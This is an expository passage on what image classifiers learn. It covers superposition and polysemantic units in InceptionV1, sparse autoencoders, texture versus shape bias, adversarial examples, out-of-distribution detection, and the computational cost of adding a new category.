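In the layer after its car detector, InceptionV1 has no pure car unit and instead spreads the car feature over several units that mostly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues call this superposition, and they think it lets a network store more features than it has units.

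Suppose a layer has only two units, with values $a$ and $b$. A pug gives (1, 0), a greyhound (0, 1) and a car (0.7, 0.7). The next layer can still recover all three:

$$\text{pug} = \max(0,\, a-b), \qquad \text{greyhound} = \max(0,\, b-a), \qquad \text{car} = \max(0,\, a+b-1)$$

The car gives 0 for both breeds and 0.4 for car, while each dog gives 1 for its own breed and 0 for everything else. The scheme fails if a pug and a greyhound appear in the same place, because the values are then (1, 1) and the network detects a car and no dogs. Superposition therefore works best for things that rarely occur together. More units can represent many more features, because the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of units.

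The network first builds its car detector from wheels and windows, and only then stores the result in dog units, so the shared units do not prove that learning about dogs helps with cars. Another unit in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Synthetic images made to activate it contain whiskers, furry legs and shiny bonnets, which have no visual property common to all of them.

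Researchers call units that respond to several unrelated features polysemantic. These units make a network hard to interpret. If one unit that responds to five features feeds another that responds to five, the single weight between them covers 25 possible connections between features. The same layer can also contain units that respond to only one feature. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) suggests that a network may reserve whole units for its most important or frequent features and compress the rest into shared units. In a network trained on dogs, any feature useful for recognising trucks would probably be among those compressed.

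### Matching units to a list of concepts

Naming units by eye is slow and leaves room for wishful thinking. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, automated it. They assembled a collection of images with labels for about 1,200 concepts, including objects, parts, materials, textures and colours, and most of the labels mark the exact pixels that the concept covers. For each unit, they found the threshold that its value exceeds at only 0.5 per cent of all image positions. They then compared the region above the threshold, $A$, with the region that each concept covers, $B$:

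$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

This ratio, called intersection over union, is 1 if the regions coincide and 0 if they don't overlap. A unit counts as a detector if its best match scores above 0.04. Even a good match can score low because the unit's region is small by design. If dogs covered 5 per cent of all pixels, a unit that was active only on dogs could score at most 0.10, and a random region would score about 0.005. A unit could still pass with more than half of its active region outside the dogs.

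Bau and colleagues asked people to check the automatic labels for units in an AlexNet trained to classify scenes. Raters agreed on a meaning for 194 of the 256 units in its last convolutional layer. For these units, they accepted 71 per cent of the automatic labels and 91 per cent of labels written by people.

The researchers then replaced the 256 outputs with 256 random mixtures of them, using a rotation that a later layer could exactly undo. The mixtures contained the same information but matched 80 per cent fewer concepts. So a network could be equally accurate with far fewer readable units, and someone who found no wheel unit in a dog network could still build a truck detector on its features.

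The training task affected which detectors appeared. Networks trained on scene labels developed more kinds of object detector than those trained on ImageNet's object labels, perhaps because one scene contains many objects. A network that learned to add colour to black-and-white photographs had almost no colour detectors. Bau and colleagues suggest that units come to represent what the training task requires.

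However, a task can require a network to recognise things that its labels don't name. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) examined a network trained to name 365 kinds of scene. They scored the 512 units of its last convolutional layer against 1,825 concepts, this time using another network to mark the pixels. The units matched 93 concepts: 51 objects, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours.

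One unit detected aeroplanes, although the training labels included only places such as "runway" and "hangar". A simple threshold on this unit's output separated aeroplanes from other objects in ImageNet photographs with 85.6 per cent balanced accuracy, where guessing gives 50 per cent. The network had learned this category without labels for it, but aeroplanes appeared in its training photographs and helped it to recognise runways. Trucks in the background of dog photographs give a network no comparable help in telling breeds apart.

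### What happens when researchers remove units

Bau and colleagues then switched off units in the scene network without retraining it. They ranked the units by how much each one mattered for recognising ski resorts:

| Units left in the last convolutional layer | Ski resort or not | All 365 scenes |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| All but the 4 most important | 64.0% | not reported |
| All but the 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
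| Only the 20 most important | 77.7% | 2.1% |
| Chance | 50% | 0.27% |

The four most important units detected snow, mountains, houses and trees, so the network evidently recognises a ski resort through parts that also occur in other scenes. Removing the 20 units lowered overall accuracy by 0.7 points. Ski resorts are one class in 365, so failing on all of them could account for at most 0.27 points of that drop, and accuracy on other scenes must have fallen slightly as well. The same test gave similar results across all the classes, and the units that mattered to many classes were also the ones that best matched a concept.

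An earlier study, *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018), found that removing units selective for one class did no more damage to overall accuracy than removing others. The two findings are compatible, despite the apparent contradiction, because a unit can be vital for recognising ski resorts and still make almost no difference to accuracy averaged over hundreds of classes.

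Ablation shows which units a particular network uses, but another network might not need them. Other researchers have removed many units and recovered the lost accuracy by retraining. The name "bed detector" is a fair description of a unit only when the network is shown ordinary photographs. When Bau and colleagues imperceptibly changed a photograph of a ski resort so that the network classified it as a bedroom, the network's "bed" and "sofa" units responded where there was no furniture.

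### Unpacking mixed units with sparse autoencoders

If features are spread over many units, examining one unit at a time is the wrong method. Many researchers now train a second, small network called a sparse autoencoder on the representations of the first. It converts each representation $h$ into a longer list of features, $z$, and then rebuilds $h$ from that list:

$$z = \max(0,\, W_e h + c), \qquad \hat{h} = W_d z + b, \qquad \text{loss} = \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

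$W_e$ and $W_d$ are tables of weights, and $b$ and $c$ are constants. The first part of the loss penalises inaccurate rebuilding, and the second penalises using many features at a time, with $\lambda$ setting the strength of the second penalty. The three formulas for recovering the pug, the greyhound and the car from two units are a small example of $z$. To rebuild the car, the autoencoder multiplies the feature value 0.4 by the stored direction (1.75, 1.75), which gives (0.7, 0.7) again. The method uses no labels, so someone still has to work out what each feature means.

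*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied this method to the network that Olah and colleagues had studied. It found additional curve detectors for angles to which no single unit seemed to respond, and it split some of the mixed units into purer features. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) reports features that are spread across several layers as well as several units.

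Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, examined a network trained to classify aircraft, which is closer to a dogs-only classifier. Several features corresponded to recognisable aircraft structures. Sharma blurred the matching image patches and suppressed selected features to see how the logits changed, and concluded that the features were relevant to the classes but only partly interpretable, and some still mixed unrelated things. *Sparse CLIP* (2026) trains CLIP itself to use few features at a time, without a separate autoencoder, and gets features similar to those that autoencoders find.

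Recent tests suggest that many of these features are harder to interpret than the best examples imply. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained autoencoders in 27 combinations of method, network and image collection. They gave a language model captions of image patches and the strength of a feature on each patch, and asked it to guess what the feature detected. The model then used its guess to predict the feature's strength on patches from other images. The average correlations between predicted and actual strength ranged from 0.02 to 0.43, where 1 would be perfect prediction, although the autoencoders accounted for 89 to 99 per cent of the variation in the original representations.

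Chiaburu and colleagues acknowledge that poor captions could have caused some of these low scores. The language model's scores had a correlation of 0.62 with those of human participants, but the comparison covered only 14 images and two features ("branches" and "water"). They also found that the usual measures of interpretability mostly did not correlate with one another, a result that is harder to dismiss. A researcher could therefore make the same autoencoder look good or bad by choosing the measure.

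Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, used a more direct test. They edited photographs of birds to change one attribute at a time, such as a plain belly to a striped one. After that edit, a feature for stripes should switch on and one for plain bellies should switch off. Features from untrained autoencoders scored close to zero on this test, whereas one commonly used measure barely distinguished trained autoencoders from untrained ones.

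With one common type of autoencoder, adding features improved the match with the attribute labels, up to 2,048 features. But the response to edited images peaked with fewer features and then fell sharply. A feature can match "striped belly" across a collection because it detects a species or habitat that goes with stripes, and editing the belly reveals this. Klotz and colleagues also used labels for each attribute to train ordinary probes on the same representations, and these probes matched the labels much better than any of the autoencoders did. The representations evidently contained information that the autoencoders had not isolated as separate features.

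Researchers still disagree about how readable networks are. Olah and colleagues spent thousands of hours studying units and concluded that most units, or at least directions, are understandable. But *ESSI* (2026) calls easily readable units "the exception, not the norm".

### Parts and poses without behaviour

The circuits that Olah and colleagues describe are good evidence against the strongest version of a belief they complain is widespread, that image networks detect only texture. A patch of fur has the same texture whichever way the dog faces, but the dog-head circuit distinguishes left from right and depends on the neck being in the right place. The car detector depends on wheels being below windows. Both reflect knowledge of how objects are put together, which is part of understanding in the working sense used here. Texture can still reach the output layer by other routes, and only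 tests with altered images can measure how much the final answer depends on this knowledge.

Networks can also represent relations between objects. Bau and colleagues examined a network trained without labels to generate pictures of churches. When they switched on 20 units associated with doors, the network added a door of a suitable size and style to a building, but it almost never put one in a tree or the sky. It had learned from photographs where doors appear, but had no comparable source of information about people walking through them.

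The same limit applies to dogs. Nothing in the dog-head circuit, as Olah and colleagues describe it, represents barking, hunger or chasing a ball, and a network doesn't need these concepts to predict breed labels. However, inspection cannot prove that such knowledge is absent, because researchers find only the concepts they test for, and a feature may be spread over hundreds of units. A probe trained to separate breeds that pull sleds from breeds that don't might well succeed, because sled dogs tend to have thick coats and sturdy bodies. This would show that the network represents visible signs of the ability, but the probe would have learned the connection between those signs and pulling a sled from its own labels.

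## Tests with altered, unusual and unfamiliar images

InceptionV1 has units that respond to a dog's head only if the neck is on the correct side, but this doesn't show how much the network's final answer depends on them. To find out, researchers change one cue in an image, keep the object the same and check whether the answer changes. Changing only one cue is difficult, and much of the disagreement about these tests is about what else changed.

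### New backgrounds

Each automatic wildlife camera stays in one place, so the background hardly varies between its photographs. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) used this in *Recognition in Terra Incognita* to test how well a network recognises familiar animals in unfamiliar places. They fine-tuned a network pretrained on ImageNet to name 15 kinds of animal, using 13,553 photographs from ten cameras in the American Southwest. They then tested it on photographs from the same cameras on other days and from nine new cameras in the same region.

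The network misclassified 19 per cent of the photographs from familiar cameras and 41 per cent of those from new ones. The mix of species was similar in both sets, so it probably doesn't explain the difference. When Beery and colleagues removed most of the background by cropping each picture to a box around the animal, the error rates fell to 8 and 20 per cent, but the network still made 2.4 times as many mistakes at new locations. Some of the remaining gap may come from lighting, camera angle or the strip of background inside the box, which also change with location. Researchers still use these photographs for such tests. *WildIng* (2026), for example, pairs them with pictures from the African savanna to study recognition across continents.

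Beery and colleagues also describe a commercial image-labelling service whose top label for a cow in a pasture was "cow", with 99 per cent confidence, but whose top five labels for a cow on a beach included "water" and "beach" and no animal. Nautilus' *This Neural Net Hallucinates Sheep* (2018) has similar examples from a Microsoft service, which tagged empty green hillsides with "sheep" and labelled sheep indoors as cats. These are hand-picked mistakes from old products, so they don't show how common the problem was.

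Probably the best-known example of a shortcut is a classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow behind them. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro and colleagues (2016) designed it to fail by training it on just 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They also used features from an early layer of an Inception network, which probably contained plenty of information about snow and little about the shape of a wolf's face. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light area at the bottom of the picture.

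Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether people would notice that a classifier was relying on snow in the background. They showed ten of the classifier's answers, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Ten students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After the researchers marked the parts of each image that had most influenced the answer, only three students trusted the classifier, and 25 mentioned snow. The experiment shows that a classifier can rely entirely on the background and still look competent, but it does not show how often ordinary training produces such a classifier.

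### A cat in elephant skin

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested texture, a cue that is part of the object itself. They used style transfer to combine the shape of one object with the surface of another. One picture showed a cat with the wrinkled grey skin of an elephant. An ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 classified it as an Indian elephant with 64 per cent probability.

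The full test had 1,280 such pictures and 16 categories, including dog, cat, car and truck. All four networks in the study had correctly classified the original pictures. People saw each image for 0.3 seconds and then clicked on one of 16 icons. The researchers calculated

$$\text{shape share} = \frac{\text{answers matching the shape}}{\text{answers matching the shape} + \text{answers matching the texture}}$$

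| | Shape share |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

GoogLeNet is another name for InceptionV1, the design in which Olah and colleagues found the dog-head circuit. A network of this design can evidently compute how an object's parts fit together and still give an answer that matches the texture. However, the shape share leaves out answers that match neither shape nor texture, so a network that gave 20 shape answers, 60 texture answers and 20 others would have a shape share of 25 per cent. A substantial proportion of the pictures were also hard for both people and networks.

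ImageNet itself may encourage this behaviour. Geirhos and colleagues tested a network that could only combine evidence from patches of 9 by 9 pixels, so it could not compare distant parts of an object. The correct class was still among its top five answers for 70 per cent of ImageNet's test images. If small patches are enough for this accuracy, training on ImageNet does little to make a network learn an object's overall shape.

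The researchers then repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting, which kept the outlines but removed any reliable link between texture and label. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures had a shape share of 81 per cent. The architecture was the same as before, so the preference for texture must have come largely from the training images.

Shape-based features also carried over better. The network trained on painted pictures put the correct class in its top five for 82.6 per cent of ordinary photographs, whereas the network trained on photographs did so for 16.4 per cent of painted pictures. When reused for object detection on PASCAL, a network trained on both kinds of picture and then fine-tuned on photographs scored 75.1, compared with 70.7 for the one trained on photographs alone. Varying the dogs' textures during training might therefore help if a dog network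 is to be reused for trucks.

### Glass animals and scrambled silhouettes

In *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018) tested two ImageNet networks, AlexNet and the deeper VGG-19, on images of objects without their normal surfaces. They used photographs of 20 glass figurines that people recognise easily, and neither network's top answer was correct for any of them. VGG-19's top answer was "can opener" for a glass polar bear and "web site" for a goose. The networks did no better with 40 outline drawings.

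By contrast, VGG-19 had the correct class among its top five answers for 20 of the 40 black silhouettes, which would be almost impossible without some information about shape. It succeeded with 13 of the 20 man-made objects but only 7 of the 20 animals. Baker and colleagues suggest that the network recognised short stretches of contour, such as the curve of a French horn. These are often distinctive in man-made objects, while many animals differ mainly in their overall proportions.

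To test this idea, they cut up six silhouettes that VGG-19 had classified correctly and rearranged the pieces. This preserved most of the local edges but destroyed the overall shape. The correct class stayed in VGG-19's top five for five of the six. People who saw the scrambled shapes for one second named only 23 per cent of them, compared with 97 per cent of intact silhouettes. When they gave the original silhouettes saw-toothed edges, people recognised them without difficulty, but the network could no longer classify them accurately.

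Six silhouettes are a small sample, and top-five scoring is lenient. But the two alterations had opposite effects on people and on the network, which is hard to explain if both use shape in the same way. *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks*, a later paper from the same group, also distinguishes local contours, which these networks use, from global shape, which they seem unable to use.

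### Does the texture bias exist?

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025), Burgert, Stoll and colleagues argue that pictures like the elephant-skinned cat push networks towards texture answers and people towards shape answers. The texture fills the whole picture, including the background, while the shape occupies only part of it. The transferred "texture" also contains colours and small contours. People chose their answers by clicking on icons showing each object's silhouette, which may have encouraged them to match shapes.

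Burgert and colleagues therefore weakened one cue at a time in ordinary photographs. To disrupt overall shape, they cut each photograph into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the pieces, and to disrupt local shape they did the same with a 6-by-6 grid. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but mostly keeps edges, and removed colour by converting the image to greyscale. They used 50 photographs from each of 16 categories and compared networks with 20 people, who chose from a list of written names. The table shows how much of its original accuracy each kept:

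| | 3-by-3 shuffle | 6-by-6 shuffle | Texture reduced | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ConvNeXtV2, a newer convolutional network | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| CLIP vision transformer | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The 6-by-6 shuffle reduced the basic ResNet-50's accuracy far more than the loss of texture did. Burgert and colleagues conclude that the network relies mainly on local shape, and that better training can reduce this reliance. The 3-by-3 shuffle hardly affected people either, so they too can often recognise an object from large pieces in the wrong order if the photograph keeps its normal surface detail.

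The comparison between texture and shape isn't quite fair, because the alterations differ in strength. The researchers measured this on a sample of ImageNet pictures and found that the smoothing filter left about 52 per cent of the texture, while the 6-by-6 shuffle left about 18 per cent of the shape. Shuffling also adds false edges where the pieces meet. A stronger texture filter might have reduced accuracy more, but it would also have blurred the shapes. However, further tests that suppressed two cues at once support the researchers' conclusion. Networks did best when only shape remained, worse with only texture, and very badly with only colour.

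The two sets of results can still both be right, because tests with conflicting cues measure which cue has more influence, while tests that suppress a cue measure whether the network can classify images without it. Suppose a network gives each class 2 points if the shape matches and 3 if the fur or skin matches. An ordinary cat gets 5 points for "cat" and 0 for "elephant". A cat in elephant skin gets 2 for "cat" and 3 for "elephant", so the network classifies every such picture as an elephant. If the researchers instead remove the fur without replacing it, "cat" wins by 2 to 0 and the network loses no accuracy.

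Both results can vary with the kind of images a network is trained on. Burgert and colleagues found that networks trained on medical images relied more on colour, while those trained on satellite and aerial images relied more on texture.

### Unusual views

People usually photograph a chair upright and from the front, so a network may learn to recognise only that view. Barbu and colleagues built the ObjectNet test collection to reduce this bias. According to *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022), paid online workers photographed household objects against various backgrounds and at different rotations and viewpoints. ObjectNet has 113 categories that overlap with ImageNet's, containing 18,574 images in total. Barbu and colleagues found that leading networks in 2019 scored 40 to 45 points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet, but this doesn't show how current networks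 perform.

Part of the drop came from other objects in the photographs rather than from unusual views. *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020) argues that many of the photographs show cluttered rooms, so a network could correctly identify something in the picture and still be marked wrong. Cropping each photograph to the intended object raised the scores. *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021) estimates that cropping could recover at most about 30 points, leaving a gap of at least 15. Viewpoint, rotation and partly hidden objects might account for the rest, but ObjectNet changes them all together, so their effects can't be separated.

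With computer-generated objects, researchers can change the view and nothing else. *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (2022) describes a set of images in which a model truck turns on each of three axes while the background stays fixed, and another in which only the background turns. *Objaverse* (2022) used a large library of 3D models to test versions of CLIP, showing each object from 12 random angles against a plain background. It concluded that these versions of CLIP were "strongly overfit to standard views of objects". Background clutter can't explain this result, although a computer-generated object on a blank background is itself unusual for a network trained on photographs.

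### Changes too small to see

An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered very slightly in order to change a network's answer. The alteration, $\delta$, is the one that raises the loss most while changing no pixel value by more than a small amount, $\epsilon$:

$$\max_{\delta}\; L(x+\delta,\, y) \quad \text{where every } |\delta_i| \le \epsilon$$

A simplified calculation shows how such small changes can matter. ResNet-18 takes 150,528 pixel values, and in any one region of its inputs, the difference between its logits for "dog" and "truck" is a weighted sum of these values. Suppose every weight has a size of 0.005. Changing each pixel value by 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1, in the direction that favours "truck" shifts the difference by 150,528 × 0.01 × 0.005, or about 7.5. If "dog" was ahead by 5, which gives it a probability of over 99 per cent between the two classes, it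 is now behind by 2.5. Ordinary noise rarely has this effect because random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, typically shifting the difference by only about 0.02.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that the small changes in these examples exploit real patterns, which people can't see but which predict the correct label in ordinary photographs. They call these patterns non-robust features because a tiny change to the image can reverse them.

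In their best-known experiment, they altered thousands of images imperceptibly until a trained network assigned each one to a randomly chosen class, then labelled the images with those classes. A photograph of a dog might be labelled "truck", for example, so the labels had no connection with the visible objects. A new network trained only on these apparently mislabelled pictures could still classify normal photographs. It must have learned about trucks from patterns hidden in pictures of dogs and other things.

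The first network had already learned from labelled trucks, and the alterations passed some of that information to the new network, much as the teacher's probabilities did in Asano and Saeed's experiment with a single photograph. The result therefore does not show that ordinary dog photographs can teach a network about trucks. But it supports Ilyas and colleagues' claim that the patterns are predictive, since otherwise the new network would have failed on normal photographs.

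Researchers have since disputed how much the explanation covers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) proposes a stricter test, arguing that a network should be able to learn good representations from truly useful features alone. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) argues that some adversarial examples exploit weaknesses in one network's weights rather than predictive patterns. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many of the hidden patterns are small pieces of meaningful features, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers.

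If Ilyas and colleagues are right about even some of these cases, people ignore something true that the network has learned about photographs of dogs. They will still call the animal a dog because they see that it hasn't changed.

### Categories the network never learned

A dog/cat network has no correct answer for a truck, but its confidence might still reveal that the image is unfamiliar. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) tested the simplest way to use that confidence in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. They treated an image as unfamiliar if the highest softmax probability for any class fell below a threshold.

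They measured AUROC, which doesn't require choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a random familiar image gets a higher score than a random unfamiliar one. Guessing gives 50 per cent, and perfect separation gives 100. For a network trained on CIFAR-10's ten classes and shown photographs of scenes, AUROC was 95 per cent, even though the network's average confidence on the scenes was 72 per cent. A network trained on handwritten digits had an average confidence of 91 per cent on random noise, but AUROC was still 90 per cent because its confidence on real digits was usually even higher.

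A network's probability can be badly misleading about one picture and still be useful for comparing pictures. If a dog/cat network gave most dogs 99 per cent and most trucks 90 per cent, a threshold of 95 per cent would reject most trucks. The theorem about confidence far from the training data means that no such threshold can work for every possible input, but one may work for most photographs. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) reports that this simple thresholding method was still not easy to beat five years later.

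Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, found that networks that were more accurate on familiar classes also tended to be better at detecting new ones. They trained networks on some classes from small image collections and held back the rest. Accuracy on the familiar classes had a correlation of 0.95 with AUROC for detecting the new ones. They then tested ImageNet networks on two sets of 1,000 new categories. The correlation was 0.88 for categories similar to ImageNet's and 0.63 for dissimilar ones. Within the ResNet family, it was nearly perfect for both.

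Vaze and colleagues suggest that more accurate networks also have better calibrated probabilities, meaning that answers given with 80 per cent confidence are right about 80 per cent of the time. But calibration concerns images of familiar classes, so it doesn't guarantee that a network's confidence will be reliable on trucks. A network that is good at rejecting new classes also isn't necessarily a good starting point for learning them. Vaze and colleagues improved rejection partly with label smoothing, one of the choices that made frozen features less reusable in Kornblith and colleagues' experiments. Harun and colleagues found a similar trade-off between layers.

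Recent results show how much the difficulty depends on the new category. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) lists these figures for one network trained on ImageNet. The third column uses the customary threshold, which accepts 95 per cent of familiar images:

| Source of unfamiliar images | AUROC, highest probability | Unfamiliar images wrongly accepted | AUROC, best of eight methods |
|---|---|---|---|
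| Categories similar to ImageNet's (SSB-hard) | 76.9% | 74.5% | 80.6% |
| Other objects outside ImageNet's classes (NINCO) | 84.4% | 61.0% | 90.2% |
| Surfaces and materials (Textures) | 85.0% | 53.1% | 90.8% |
| Varied web photographs (OpenImage-O) | 90.0% | 44.0% | 96.1% |
| Nature photographs (iNaturalist) | 94.0% | 27.4% | 99.3% |

Although its AUROC was 76.9 per cent, the network would accept three-quarters of the similar categories as familiar at this threshold. By analogy, a network trained on dogs should reject trucks more reliably than wolves. These figures can't show how well it would do, because they come from a network that had learned 1,000 classes, and Vaze and colleagues tested none that had learned fewer than four.

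Rejection can depend on shortcuts too. If the familiar and unfamiliar images come from different collections, a method may separate them by lighting, framing or image quality without detecting a new kind of object. Vaze and colleagues chose their new categories from the wider ImageNet collection partly to avoid this. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) goes further and takes its 655 unfamiliar images from ImageNet's own validation set. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a comparison of nearly 40 methods, also considers familiar classes in altered form. A good system should accept a dog in strange lighting and reject a truck in normal lighting, which it can't do if it rejects anything unusual.

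Broad training seems to help networks detect unfamiliar images. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) compared several large pre-trained models without further training. It scored each image by its distance from the most similar familiar images, and features from DINOv2, a self-supervised model, gave much better results than the others. Fine-tuning DINOv2 on ImageNet's labels worsened its results on three of four image collections. However, DINOv2's training images were so varied that they may already have included many of the supposedly unfamiliar categories.

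### From using a shortcut to lacking understanding

A network that recognises cows on grass but not on a beach fails part of the working test of understanding, which requires correct answers when surface cues change. However, the evidence doesn't show that the network has learned nothing about cows except that they stand on grass.

Baker and colleagues call the difficulty "the latency problem": a network may contain information about shape that other cues override in its final answer. Burgert and colleagues note that earlier studies found shape features in the deeper layers of networks that don't consistently use them to classify. Someone could test for this by freezing the network and training a new output layer on images in which the shortcut no longer works. If accuracy recovers, the frozen layers already contained the information needed, and the old output layer wasn't using it properly.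 The stylised training that Geirhos and colleagues used can't show whether the information was already there, because it changed the features as well.

Another reply is that people use shortcuts too. Biologists who label wildlife photographs often can't identify a blurred animal from a single frame, so they look at other frames from the same sequence. This is a sensible use of context and doesn't suggest that they don't understand what a coyote is. People also lost about a quarter of their accuracy when Burgert and colleagues cut photographs into 36 pieces and shuffled them, so they depend on local shape too.

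This reply shows that relying on a cue is compatible with understanding, but it doesn't show that networks and people are alike. A person who usually recognises elephants by their grey skin can still recognise one made of glass. The networks that Baker and colleagues tested mostly had no other cue to use when the usual surface was missing. Their failure without the cue is therefore stronger evidence against understanding than their use of it.

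Networks differ widely on that measure. After the 36-piece shuffle, the basic ResNet-50 kept 28 per cent of its accuracy, while the CLIP transformer kept 76 per cent, the same as people. But other versions of CLIP had trouble with rotated objects, and vision-language models can make mistakes about animals with altered bodies.

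## What it costs to add categories

A popular argument is that a truck detector needs its own images, labels and computation. We can estimate the computation for ResNet-50, a network whose details are public. According to *resnet50*, a documentation page for the software library PyTorch, the network has 25,557,032 weights and constants and classifies an image in 4.09 billion steps. Each step is a multiplication and an addition, so the total is about 8.2 billion operations. The network represents an image with 2,048 features, so a new class needs 2,049 numbers (one weight per feature and a constant), or 0.008 per cent of the network's total. ImageNet already includes pickup trucks, so "truck" here stands for any category missing from the network's list.

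### One category at three prices

A guide from a research organisation that studies trends in AI, Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, gives the usual rule of thumb. In slightly more general form, it is

$$\text{operations} = \text{images} \times \text{passes} \times \text{operations per image} \times u$$

where $u$ is 1 if the network only processes the images and 3 if training also updates all its weights. Updating costs more because backpropagation does two further calculations in each layer, each about as large as the original one. The first works out how the loss changes with the layer's weights, and the second how it changes with the layer's inputs, which the layer before it needs.

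Suppose someone has 1,000 labelled photographs, half of trucks and half of other things. The method that needs the least computation is to freeze the network and train one new output row. Each photograph goes through the network once, and the computer stores its 2,048 feature values. Training the row on them takes about 12,000 operations per photograph, so a hundred passes add 0.015 per cent to the computation already used to run the photographs through the network.

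Fine-tuning the whole network requires the full calculation on every pass. The table below uses Kornblith and colleagues' averages of 26 passes for fine-tuning and 444 for training from random weights. These averages are only a rough guide because they come from a different network and mostly larger image collections.

Training ResNet-50 from scratch on all of ImageNet, with the trucks added, takes the most computation. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), who introduced the network in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, trained on batches of 256 images for up to 600,000 steps. That is 153.6 million images, or about 120 passes through the training set.

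| Method | Labelled images | Passes | Operations | Time on one GPU | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New output row, frozen features | 1,000 | 1 | 8.2 × 10¹² | 0.3 seconds | 1 |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 1,000 | 26 | 6.4 × 10¹⁴ | 25 seconds | 78 |
| From scratch, new photographs only | 1,000 | 444 | 1.1 × 10¹⁶ | 7 minutes | 1,332 |
| From scratch, all of ImageNet | 1.28 million | 120 | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ | 40 hours | 461,000 |

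The times are for an average 2021 graphics processor (GPU) running at 40 per cent of its top speed, both figures from Epoch AI. They exclude the time to load images and any failed attempts to find good settings. The third method would probably produce a poor detector, though it takes little computing time, because 1,000 photographs are very few for training 23.5 million shared weights from scratch.

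In *A Transfer Learning Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification*, Abou Baker, Zengeler and Handmann (2022) took eleven networks pretrained on ImageNet and retrained them on five image collections, the smallest of which had 245 training pictures of ants and bees. Training only the output layers took less time than fine-tuning the whole network. They recommend training only the output layers when labels are scarce, and full fine-tuning when labels are plentiful.

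Adding categories takes labelling as well as computation. If a person takes ten seconds to label each photograph, 1,000 labels take almost three hours, while the GPU trains the new row in less than a second. But methods that use more computation don't always need more labelling. Retraining on all of ImageNet requires no more new labels than the method that uses the least computation, because ImageNet's 1.28 million labels already exist.

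### A few photographs and their average

It is also possible to add a class without any training at all. Someone runs a few truck photographs through the network and averages their representations:

$$c_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i$$

Here $h_i$ is the representation of photograph $i$, and $c_k$ is the average representation for class $k$, called its prototype. The network assigns each new image to the class with the nearest prototype.

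Suppose there are only two features, wheels and fur. Three truck photographs have the values (2, 0), (4, 1) and (3, 2), so the truck prototype is their average, (3, 1). The dog prototype is (0, 4). A new image at (2, 1) has a squared distance of 1 from the truck prototype and 13 from the dog prototype, so it is classified as a truck.

Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017), in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*, point out that this is an ordinary output layer in disguise. Expanding the squared distance gives

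$$-\lVert h - c_k \rVert^2 = -\lVert h \rVert^2 + 2c_k \cdot h - \lVert c_k \rVert^2$$

The first term on the right is the same for every class, so it can't affect the answer. The rest is a logit with weights $2c_k$ and constant $-\lVert c_k \rVert^2$. In the example, the truck's weights are (6, 2) and its constant is −10, which gives the new image a logit of 4 for truck. Its logit for dog is −8. The difference of 12 equals the difference between the squared distances. So averaging five truck photographs produces a complete output row. This takes about 41 billion operations, the number ResNet-50 uses to process five images.

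The method depends on photographs of the same class having similar representations. To encourage this, Snell and colleagues trained their network on thousands of small practice problems. Each problem used a random selection of classes, with some images to compute the averages and others to test them. They then tested the network on 20 ImageNet classes it had not trained on, five at a time, so guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time. The network was right 49.4 per cent of the time with one labelled image per class and 68.2 per cent with five. Giving each image the label of the nearest example, using features from an ordinary classifier, was right 28.9 and 49.8 per cent of the time.

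Training on practice problems with 20 classes gave better results than training on problems with five, even though the final test had only five. Snell and colleagues suggest that the harder problems force the network to make finer distinctions. That agrees with the earlier evidence that detailed labels produce more useful features.

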